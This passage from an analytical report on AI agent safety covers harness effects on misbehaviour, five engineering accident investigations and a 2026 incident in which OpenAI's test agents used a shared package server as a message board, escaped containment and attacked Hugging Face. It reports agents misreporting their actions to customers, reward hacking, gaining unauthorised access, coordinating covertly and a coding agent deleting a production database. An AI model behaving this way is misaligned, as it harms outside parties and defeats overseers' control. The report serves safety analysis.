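Huyut also found that in 26 per cent of violations, the agent took an action and then told the customer it had not. Someone reading only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. This is a strong reason to distrust question-and-answer tests as a measure of how an agent acts.

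### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

A harness can also make a model much safer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. In its August report on the incident, the company wrote that this tendency "can drop over 100x" with the harness and system prompt it uses for ChatGPT.

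Later in the same report, OpenAI describes preliminary experiments in which using Codex's harness and system prompt led to a fall to less than one per cent of the baseline. The baseline there was the lighter, more generic prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. It is unclear whether OpenAI tested ChatGPT and Codex separately or whether both passages describe the same test.

OpenAI did not disclose which model it tested, how many times it ran the test, or the failure rates before and after. A hundredfold reduction from a baseline of 50 per cent would leave one failure in every 200 runs, while the same reduction from 0.1 per cent would leave one in 100,000. If the baseline rate is b, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the new rate is below b/100 takes about 300/b runs without a failure, or about 3,000 runs for a baseline of 10 per cent. "Can drop" could also describe either a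 typical result or the best one.

OpenAI didn't report separate results for the system prompt and the rest of the harness, either, so a customer that writes its own harness doesn't know whether copying a few sentences about staying within bounds would bring most of the benefit. The finding is good news for people who use OpenAI's products as supplied, but it provides little information about the software company in the example, whose harness comes from another vendor.

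### Why the results look so different

Most of the apparent conflict disappears when average differences between harnesses are separated from the results for particular combinations of model and harness. Gringras, Feng and colleagues, and Huyut all found that most harnesses differed modestly on average but that some models changed much more. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports the same pattern in how often agents damage correct work after a user wrongly says it is faulty. Grok-4.5's damage rate rose from 27.3 to 43.1 per cent when it was moved from Claude Code to another harness, OpenCode. MiniMax-M3's rate was lower outside Claude Code, and GPT-5.6-Sol's stayed between 47.9 and 49.9 per cent in every harness.

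Even a small change in a model's overall success rate can hide many changes in individual tasks. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a Qwen model got different results with the two harnesses on 134 of 570 tasks. It succeeded with only the first harness on 75 of them and with only the second on 59, so the overall success rates differed by less than three points. The study measured task completion, but a small change in the overall rate of harm could hide changes in the same way. If the software company cares most about one outcome, such as a deleted database, it needs results for tasks that could lead to it.

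The harnesses also had different purposes, so it isn't surprising that they changed behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. Gringras built plain scaffolds that reworked questions, the science harnesses were meant to make models useful to researchers, and OpenAI's production prompt includes instructions to stay within bounds.

What a study measures also matters, though the pattern is less clear. Gringras scored answers to questions and found small average effects, but Huyut scored actions and also found small ones. Lee and colleagues scored text and found some of the largest effects. So actions are not always more sensitive to the harness than answers are. But question-answering tests leave out steps on which an agent's safety depends, such as noticing which database a command will reach, so a good score is not evidence that the agent handles those steps safely.

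The developer's measured rate applies only to the set-up the developer tested, so the software company should repeat the test in its own harness, and again after a substantial change to the instructions, the tools or the model. A developer can still use model-level tests to compare versions of its model, because the differences between models are often larger than those between harnesses.

### What this means for the upper-bound argument

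The upper-bound argument needs test conditions more favourable to harm than any real deployment, and tests of the bare model do not provide them. Lee and colleagues tried four ways of asking, and for every model the highest rate in any harness exceeded the highest rate that any of the four produced without one. With a harness, the highest rate rose from 56 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.2, from 26 to 60 for GPT-5.5, from 36 to 66 for GPT-5.6-Luna and from 16 to 30 for GPT-6-Luna.

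This is consistent with the argument, whose defenders already ask testers to supply good tools and prompts, but it shows that the test conditions have to include harnesses, and probably several. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that whether a harness raises or lowers coding success depends on the model, and *Harness or Model?* (2026) found that for Claude Opus 4.8 the effect reverses between two kinds of work. A tester who uses one good harness for every model could therefore underestimate some models.

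The rates from Lee and colleagues also measure willingness rather than ability. A model that refuses a request without a harness may still be able to carry it out, so refusals are not good evidence of a limit on capability. The argument was already weaker for tendencies, which a harness can change by rewording an instruction.

OpenAI's result fits the argument better. OpenAI tested its research models with light prompts and without its production safeguards, and the tendency was higher in these tests than in its products, as an upper bound requires. But an upper bound more than a hundred times too high may not be useful. A company that relied on it could reject a product that was safe enough or pay for safeguards it did not need, so each deployer would still have to measure its own agent.

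### An experiment to separate prompts, tools and repeated calls

To test which part of a harness causes these changes, Lee and colleagues switched parts off. In STELLA, the adaptive attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded 54 per cent of the time with the full harness, 52 per cent without external tools and 56 per cent without memory. Removing the tools from another harness, Biomni, raised the rate from 56 to 60 per cent for GPT-5.5 but lowered it from 28 to 22 per cent for GPT-6-Luna. Neither tools nor memory seems to account for most of the effect, but removing a part can disrupt the rest of the harness, and Lee and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause.

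A better experiment would vary all three parts independently. For the coding agent, researchers could build a simulated company and run the same model on the same tasks in every combination of these choices:

- **Instructions:** a single sentence stating the task, or the full system prompt of a real harness.
- **Tools:** a plain shell, or the shell with all the harness's other tools.
- **Calls:** one call in which the model writes a complete script, or a loop in which it sees the result of each command before choosing the next.

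That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions. The researchers would inspect the database after each session rather than rely on the agent's account of what it did. They would also have to set the same limit on total reasoning in every condition, because OpenAI found that models were more likely to probe their test environment the longer they were allowed to work.

A loop could raise the rate of harm just by giving the model more chances to cause it. If each call independently has a probability p of causing harm, the probability of at least one harmful call in n is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 per cent and 20 calls, this is about 18 per cent. A measured rate near 18 per cent would suggest that repetition is enough to explain the harm. A rate of 40 per cent would suggest that something in the earlier steps, such as a series of failed attempts, makes the model more dangerous later. The researchers could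 estimate p by giving the model single steps from the same tasks, each with a fresh context.

The experiment would need roughly 1,400 sessions per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the rate of harm from 10 to 15 per cent. That allows about 700 sessions on each side of a comparison, with each side drawing on four of the eight conditions. Detecting a five-point change in one part's effect when another part changes would take about four times as many sessions. Feng and colleagues recorded far more, 86,496 runs, although they spread them over 11 models and 51 combinations.

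The firms in the example could use the answer to decide who should act. If the instructions cause most of the harm, the software company and the harness vendor can rewrite them in an afternoon and test the result. If the extra tools cause most of it, the software company can remove the ones it doesn't need. If the loop makes the model more dangerous as a session goes on, the harness vendor could stop the agent after several failures and ask the programmer what to do. The model developer could also train the model on long sessions with many failed attempts.

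## What accident investigations found outside the analysed system

Researchers can change a harness and rerun the same task, but they cannot run that kind of experiment on a company that has cut its staff or let a safeguard lapse over several years, so most of the evidence about those parts of a deployment comes from accidents. In some well-known cases from medicine, spaceflight, aviation and road transport, investigators compared what went wrong with what engineers had analysed or tested beforehand.

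Each of the five accidents below involves a different kind of boundary error. Investigators of the Therac-25, Ariane 5 and Boeing 737 MAX accidents describe safety assessments or tests done beforehand. For the Überlingen collision and the Uber test car crash, the boundary has to be inferred from what the organisations relied on for safety, so those two readings are less certain.

### An omitted component: the Therac-25

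The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six people massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' documents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

The Therac-25 made X-rays by firing an electron beam at a target, with about 100 times the current it used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a concentrated beam at full strength. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of them out of the new machine and relied on software instead.

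AECL analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a hazard to the combinations of events that could cause it. The engineers assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and excluded any that remained. The tree's boxes for the computer apparently covered only hardware faults, though a reader could easily have thought that the analysis included the software. AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to the computer selecting the wrong mode, without justifying either figure.

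In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray and quickly corrected it to "e" for electron. Leveson and Turner explain that the software could miss a fast correction. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The patient was due to receive 180 rads, and later simulations suggest he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. The intense beam overwhelmed the sensors, so the screen showed an underdose. The operator, who was used to harmless stoppages, pressed the key to proceed, which gave the patient a second shock. The patient died five months later. That April, a second patient at the clinic received an overdose in the same way and died within three weeks.

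An analyst could have found this hazard without finding the programming error, by including the software in the analysis as a component that might send any command and asking what else could stop the beam if the computer combined the wrong settings. The Therac-25 had no independent safeguard that could do so reliably.

AECL's later analysis of the same machine came close to this approach. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, reports that AECL treated any combination of software faults as a single event and assigned it a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. According to the sidebar, one rate cannot sensibly describe every kind of software error. But the analysis was still useful because it showed where a single fault could cause harm. It led to ten hardware changes, most significantly interlocks to back up the software's control of the beam. A consultant had read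 the relevant code and found no faulty path, but the code was too complex to inspire much confidence.

The Therac-20's software contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, classes of new students made unusual corrections at the keyboard that blew the machine's fuses, sometimes three times a week. The error was only a nuisance because the protective circuits kept the beam off.

A still wider boundary would have included AECL's handling of injury reports. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the failure. It changed the switch design and told hospitals that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Staff in Yakima, Washington, later cited this claim to explain why they had not believed that a patient with unexplained burns had been overdosed. Leveson and Turner had to infer most of their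 account of AECL's management and software development from letters and other documents, so their evidence about the organisation is weaker than their evidence about the machine.

### An inherited context: Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a guidance unit that engineers had taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

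One software function aligned the unit before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds so that launch teams could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but its engineers kept it to maintain commonality with Ariane 4. The function calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number went over the limit.

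The unit's computer responded by shutting down, as its specification required. The backup ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of this variable on Ariane 4. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, and nobody checked the unprotected variables against it.

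Testers had two main opportunities to find the problem. They tested the guidance unit thoroughly for environmental conditions, but not with Ariane 5's flight path. They also ran many closed-loop simulations of whole flights, in which the rocket's computer responds to simulated movement and its commands change that movement. The project originally planned to include the real guidance units in these simulations. In 1992 it replaced them with software models, partly because it considered the units already qualified by their own tests, which had not included the new flight path.

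The Inquiry Board accepted that the reasons for leaving out the real units were technically valid, but thought the decision carried a definite risk. It concluded that including them could have revealed the failure, and that a ground test of the unit alone, with simulated signals from the Ariane 5 flight path, would have revealed it. The engineers therefore needed a correct description of the environment, while a wider boundary would have helped but was not essential.

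The car industry's method for parts developed out of context addresses the same problem by requiring the supplier to state its assumptions and the integrator to check them. The Inquiry Board similarly recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the code about its input values and check each one against the equipment's limits.

### An unexamined interaction: Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. The safeguards against a collision were an air traffic controller in Zurich and TCAS, a system on each aircraft that detects others nearby and tells the crews how to avoid them, usually by having one climb and the other descend.

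*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, 2004) shows how the safeguards conflicted. Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction, unaware of either TCAS instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided at 34,890 feet.

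Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it, although the controller had acted too late to ensure the required separation. If the Tupolev had climbed, the aircraft would have moved apart. An analyst who examined TCAS and air traffic control separately could therefore have found that each gave a workable instruction.

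The BFU argued that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere comply with its instructions. But the Tupolev's operations manual gave the controller the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. TCAS also did not automatically send its instructions to the ground, so a controller could learn of them only if a crew reported them by radio. The Boeing's crew did so 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller did not notice the report.

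If the system boundary had included TCAS, the crews and the controller, the analysis would have shown that both TCAS and the controller could give a crew commands, and that the controller had no reliable way to find out which command TCAS had issued. An analyst could then have asked which command the crew should follow. After the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous.

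A still wider boundary would have included the air traffic control company. The controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual warning of an approaching conflict, but nobody had told him. The work had also cut the main telephone lines, and the backup line had a fault. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by phone. The aircraft collided after the crews had received warnings because TCAS and the controller gave conflicting instructions, but the company's staffing and maintenance help explain why the controller noticed the danger so late.

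### A person treated as a constant: the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019. In both accidents, an automatic function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when it should not have.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how Boeing had assessed this failure. Boeing had included pilots in the assessment, but assumed that they would recognise the problem and respond in a certain way. The board found that the accident crews' responses did not match those assumptions.

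Besides the unwanted nose-down movement, the crews faced other alerts set off by unreliable altitude and speed readings, and on the Ethiopian flight a recorded voice also warned "Don't sink". Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, told reporters that this was "the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator", according to the news site HeraldNet. Schulze added that years of research had shown that competing alarms can keep pilots from responding as designers intend. Aerospace America, a magazine for aerospace engineers, quotes the NTSB's finding that the alerts did not prompt the accident pilots to carry out the correct procedure immediately.

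A sensor fault that triggers MCAS can also make it harder for the crew to recover, so an analyst cannot treat the fault and the crew's response as independent. Let F be the sensor fault with all its effects in the cockpit, and R a successful recovery. The probability of an accident through this route is

P(F) × P(no R | F)

A simulator test without the other alerts measures how often crews fail to recover when the nose movement is the only problem. Suppose for illustration that crews fail once in 1,000 attempts in that test but once in five with all the alerts. An analyst who relied on the test would underestimate the risk by a factor of 200, even with the right probability for the fault itself.

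To see how several simultaneous alerts could affect the crew's response, the analyst had to trace the fault through the whole cockpit instead of assessing MCAS separately. The NTSB recommended that assessments consider every alert that could affect that response. It also found that guidance from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), allowed manufacturers to make assumptions about pilots without clearly telling them to consider several alerts at once, so a manufacturer could follow the guidance and still miss the problem.

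### An organisation left out: Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* (Bus & Motorcoach News) quotes the NTSB's finding that the automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

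Uber relied on a human operator in the driver's seat to intervene when the system failed. The operator was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019). NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and lists Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

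Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Fortune reports that the unit running the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. If an analyst assumes that one operator is always attentive, removing the second appears not to reduce safety. An analyst who included the company in the system would have asked how long one person can watch a car that usually drives itself, and who would notice if they stopped watching. A camera inside the car recorded where the operator was looking, but this could prevent a crash only if someone acted on the recording in time.

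Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have correctly identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If so, better engineering inside the car could have prevented this death. But engineers can fix a known failure much more easily than they can anticipate the next one. Uber was testing the cars because their software was unfinished, so it would still have needed the operator for failures its engineers had not yet found.

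### How often a wider boundary was necessary

The table gives the type of error in each accident and a similar error that an analyst could make with the coding agent.

| Boundary error | Accident | Would a better analysis inside the old boundary have been enough? | Similar error with the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted component | Therac-25 | Probably, if it had covered the machine's software | The analyst assumes that the harness passes on every command unchanged |
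| Inherited context | Ariane 5 | Yes, with a test using the new flight path | The software company relies on test results from a different harness |
| Unexamined interaction | Überlingen | Probably not | The harness tells the agent to finish without asking, but the company's rules tell it to ask before deleting |
| Person treated as a constant | 737 MAX | Only if it had covered the cockpit's other alerts | The analyst assumes that the programmer reads every approval request, even during an outage |
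| Organisation left out | Uber | Perhaps for this crash, but not for other software failures | Nobody checks whether the reviewer still has time to read the code |

Some accidents fit more than one type. AECL reused software from machines with better hardware protection, so the Therac-25 also had an inherited context. Uber left out its own supervision and also treated its operator as a constant. The table is therefore more useful as a list of questions than as a count of how often each error occurs.

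In three of the five cases, engineers could probably have found the main technical problem without analysing the whole organisation. They needed to allow for software errors in the Therac-25, test Ariane's guidance unit with the right flight path, and include the other alerts in Boeing's simulator. These steps take much less work than adding managers, regulators and staffing to the diagram. Überlingen and Tempe are better evidence for the deployment boundary, because the safeguards depended on people whose instructions or working conditions lay outside the equipment.

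Writing down assumptions can help, but it does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. AECL wrote down that its fault tree excluded remaining software errors, yet still treated the analysis as evidence that the machine was safe. On Ariane 5, several project partners had agreed to leave the variable unprotected, but the Inquiry Board found no justification for this decision in the source code, and the volume of documentation had in effect hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The software company in the example would need to give each assumption to someone who knows enough to challenge it and has the authority to delay the agent's deployment.

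### Selection and hindsight

These five cases cannot show how much a wider boundary reduces the chance of an accident. All of them ended in failure, and engineers retell them partly because they offer clear lessons. Every analysis leaves something out, so investigators can find something outside the boundary after any accident.

To measure the benefit, one would also need to know how often analysts use narrow boundaries on systems that do not fail. Let N be a narrow analysis, W a wide one and A an accident. By Bayes' rule,

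P(A | N) / P(A | W) = [P(N | A) / P(W | A)] ÷ [P(N) / P(W)]

Accident reports provide evidence only about the first bracket on the right. Finding that 95 per cent of accidents follow narrow analyses would not by itself count against narrow analyses. If 95 per cent of all projects also use them, the two brackets are equal and projects with narrow analyses have the same accident rate as other projects.

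According to *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017), every software accident that Leveson had investigated or read reports about in 30 years followed a probabilistic risk assessment that had persuaded decision makers the accident could not happen. This is a good reason to distrust very small probabilities. It does not show that the assessments made accidents more likely, because many projects without accidents may have used them too.

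The Therac-20 and Ariane 4 partly address this problem, because each ran almost the same software as the system that failed but did not have the same accident. These comparisons are good evidence that a component can be safe in one system and dangerous in another, but weaker evidence about hazard analysis, because a better-drawn boundary was not what prevented the accident in either case.

Before an accident, a flight path or a telephone line is one of a great many possible concerns. Once investigators know that it mattered, it seems obvious that the analyst should have included it. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wrote that reviewers on a programme of that size successfully handle "literally thousands of problems and potential failures", and that design errors of this kind are not easy to detect. A wider boundary would have given the reviewers still more to consider.

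In at least three of the cases, however, people had recognised part of the problem or suggested a better test before the worst outcome:

- In September 1985, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a check on the Therac-25's turntable that did not depend on the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November. AECL had not installed it when the two patients in Tyler received their overdoses the following spring.
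- Ariane 5's engineers had planned to include the real guidance units in their flight simulations until they changed the plan in 1992.
- Two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided in January 2001 after a controller contradicted TCAS, as Albright (2012) describes. This was 17 months before Überlingen.

These examples weaken the objection that only hindsight makes the wider view seem reasonable. They also show that finding a problem may not be enough. AECL had received the recommendation for an independent check but delayed acting on it, so an analysis with a wider boundary would have prevented harm only if someone had been able to make the company respond.

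### How the investigator's scope affects the findings

Accident investigators also draw boundaries when they decide what to look for. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examines eight investigation manuals, each of which contains assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter, generally people, technology, organisations and information. It argues that the causes an investigation finds reflect these assumptions. For example, an investigator who looks only for broken parts may stop after finding one, while an investigator whose manual covers organisations is likely to find organisational causes.

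They studied manuals and did not compare teams that had investigated the same accident, so their study does not measure how much the findings would change. The Überlingen accident allows a more direct comparison. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, commissioned a second review of the evidence, and Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004) deliberately used a wider scope.

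The BFU's detailed timeline covers events in the two cockpits and starts less than 14 minutes before the collision. Johnson went back to 17:50, when the controllers came on duty, but decided this was still too late a starting point because managers had planned the maintenance earlier. In his review, he puts more emphasis on preparing for technical work and assessing its risks. He also found that the Swiss air traffic organisations lacked the experience and staff to carry out their safety procedures, and had missed opportunities to learn from two earlier incidents with similarities to the collision.

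The BFU and Johnson disagree less than it first appears. The BFU had already recorded that nobody assessed the risks of the maintenance work, but did not list this as a cause. Johnson noticed that two of the BFU's 19 recommendations, on planning maintenance and providing backup telephones, had no matching cause in the BFU's list. So the wider scope changed which facts counted as causes, as well as adding new ones. Johnson's task was to look for further recommendations, which also made him more likely to find some.

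Scope also affected what the other investigations found. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board was to determine the technical causes of the failure and whether the tests were appropriate, and most of its findings concern software and testing. The NTSB based its 737 MAX recommendations on an examination of how the United States certifies aircraft designs, and published them while the crash investigations were still under way. Its findings about assumptions and alerts may be correct without fully explaining either crash.

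An investigator's recommendations are an imperfect guide to an accident's causes. In *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg and colleagues (2010) studied why investigators do not recommend a remedy for every cause they find, including reasons beyond the cognitive and political biases that researchers usually emphasise. An analyst who counts recommendations about management, for example, may learn as much about what investigators thought they could change as about what caused the accident.

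The same flexibility makes it hard for an accident to disprove a theory about safety. Reiman and Rollenhagen observe that major accidents have contradicted existing safety models, but that people later explained the accidents in ways that fit an existing model. In the Überlingen case, advocates of a wide boundary can cite the BFU's finding that the company tolerated single-controller night shifts, and advocates of a narrow one can cite its finding that the rules for responding to TCAS were unclear.

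A better test would keep any later accident secret from the analysts, as in the fertiliser plant study of STPA and HAZOP. Researchers could collect design documents from systems that later had accidents and from similar systems that did not, then randomly assign teams to analyse each system with a narrow or a wide boundary, giving every team the same amount of time. They could then compare how many actual causes each team found and how many false alarms it raised.

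## What recent AI agent incidents show about the boundary

Until researchers run such a trial on AI agents, the best evidence comes from incidents that left detailed records. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In April, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. OpenAI and PocketOS had each relied on a limit around the agent that did not exist.

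### One container for each run

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. Each run had its own container, a closed-off environment where an agent can use tools without touching the rest of the machine. An analyst who accepted this design could have drawn the boundary around a single run, including its model, harness and container, and treated the other runs as repeats.

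But the runs shared a package server called Artifactory. Agents often need to install software packages, and OpenAI hosted the server inside its research environment so that containers would not contact public package sites directly. Many runs logged in to it with the same credential. The server was partly a safety measure, but agents could leave text on it that other agents could read. According to OpenAI, in May an agent that was missing a file left a note there asking for it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, and the server became a message board.

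METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, later sent three researchers to examine the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

A simple calculation shows why the connection mattered. Suppose an attack requires k discoveries, and each agent has a probability q of making any one of them. If n agents work in isolation, one agent has to make all k discoveries itself, so the chance that at least one agent succeeds is

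1 − (1 − q^k)^n

If the agents share what they find, each discovery needs only one discoverer, and the chance becomes

[1 − (1 − q)^n]^k

If each of 1,200 agents has a 1 per cent chance of making each of three discoveries, the chance that at least one agent ends up with all three is about 0.1 per cent in isolation and over 99.9 per cent with sharing. These inputs are invented, and real agents' chances are not independent. Still, a correct conclusion from thorough testing of one container could have been badly wrong for 1,200 connected ones. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone.

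### Three warnings and a late discovery

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem well before the attack. The dates below come from the company's technical report.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report does not say |
| 27 June | An alert about network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the package server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not be stopped |
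| 5 July | The server had failed under heavy use, and agents had gained administrator access to it | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about activity in OpenAI's own research systems | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Contacted Hugging Face, which recognised the credentials |

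The responders on 27 June knew about the message board. But OpenAI says that when the server failed a week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the board or how much the communication between agents mattered. In STPA terms, feedback had reached one controller but not the ones who needed it.

That may explain why the repair was incomplete. OpenAI fixed a security flaw in the server by removing the shared credential from new runs and blocking the known route to administrator access. But it did not separate the runs from one another, and they still shared a server. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board.

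The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. The discovery on 19 July came from an alert about different activity, inside OpenAI.

The response was far too slow to meet the timing condition for shutting down an agent, d + a + s < h. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until more than eight days after they first ran code on that server. The company now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging serious misbehaviour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A one-hour response would have been fast enough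 in this case if the monitor had flagged the activity promptly.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, though, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from new runs launched after the July restart. It would have helped only if someone had then asked what connected that run to the others.

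The reasons for the advice on 27 June also matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report includes almost none of its employees' reasoning. The on-call staff may have thought the containers were still holding, regarded cheating on tests as routine, or doubted that they had the authority to stop an expensive run. Better monitoring would address the first explanation but not the last. OpenAI plans to clarify who can pause or end an activity when a model misbehaves. Carlucci and colleagues had found that AI developers' public documents named nobody with the power to pause a model, and OpenAI's plan suggests that this authority was also unclear within the company.

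### What each boundary would have revealed

If the system boundary is drawn around the model, the main cause was a tendency to cheat, which training had rewarded. When OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs, it found, for example, that an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden piece of software had gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. In one of the runs that produced the main model in the incident, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. The model had also learned, in rare cases, to communicate through improvised channels.

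At the agent boundary, the setup lacked the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. The company had left out the filters that block dangerous cyber requests because it wanted to measure its models' maximum capabilities. The setup also lacked the production harness and system prompt behind OpenAI's later hundredfold reduction, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they run. OpenAI says the second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company checked.

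Testers who follow the upper-bound argument remove much of the protection at the agent boundary, so the test needs stronger containment than a product would. OpenAI's test instead combined a very persistent model, few restraints and a shared server.

The deployment boundary adds the server, the incident response and the choice of tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks in OpenAI's tests, and some were probably impossible. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

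(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents also joined the board more often when they had longer to reason, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. But whoever chose the tasks could have removed the broken ones or given agents an acceptable way to report that a task was impossible.

Much of the harm was to firms other than OpenAI. Besides Hugging Face, the agents got into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used a user's account on another, unnamed service. The rule of control puts these systems in the environment, but OpenAI could still have listed harm to them as a loss. Carlucci and colleagues' list of losses would have covered the damage to Hugging Face only indirectly, as harm to OpenAI's reputation or legal position.

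A wide boundary would not have been enough if it had left out training. A diagram of everything present during the July test would have included the containers, the package server, the on-call staff and the outside firms, which is far more than the model boundary covers. It would still have left out the training runs that had rewarded cheating, because they were already over. An analyst who also listed the enabling systems would have included training.

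The server also connected training and testing. Agents in training used it to exchange notes in May, and OpenAI trained the research model while the message board existed. Rebuilding the server erased the notes but not what the model had already learned. OpenAI thinks this earlier experience probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July, which would mean that a fault in the infrastructure had in effect become a tendency of the model.

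Separating the runs was probably the most effective fix for this incident, since the package server was the agents' main way to communicate and their first route to the internet. OpenAI eventually removed the server from the environment. Better training is more useful for future incidents, which may not involve a package server. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran the research model and 5 per cent ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that the weights made a difference, although the proportions also depend on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

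### The scope of the outside inquiry

The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. They agreed on seven questions covering the models and prompts involved, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, collaboration and concealment, and whether ExploitGym contributed.

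The agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and its investigation and plans to fix the problem. The inquiry could therefore describe in detail what the agents did, but could not explain how training had produced that behaviour or why OpenAI's response was slow. Two of the three early warnings fell within the permitted dates, but the inquiry could not assess how staff had handled them.

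*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls these limits "terrifying". METR itself had proposed a much broader kind of investigation a few weeks earlier, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wanted outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, search the training data for similar behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. In the actual inquiry, the researchers could not run the research model, which OpenAI had closed off even to its own staff.

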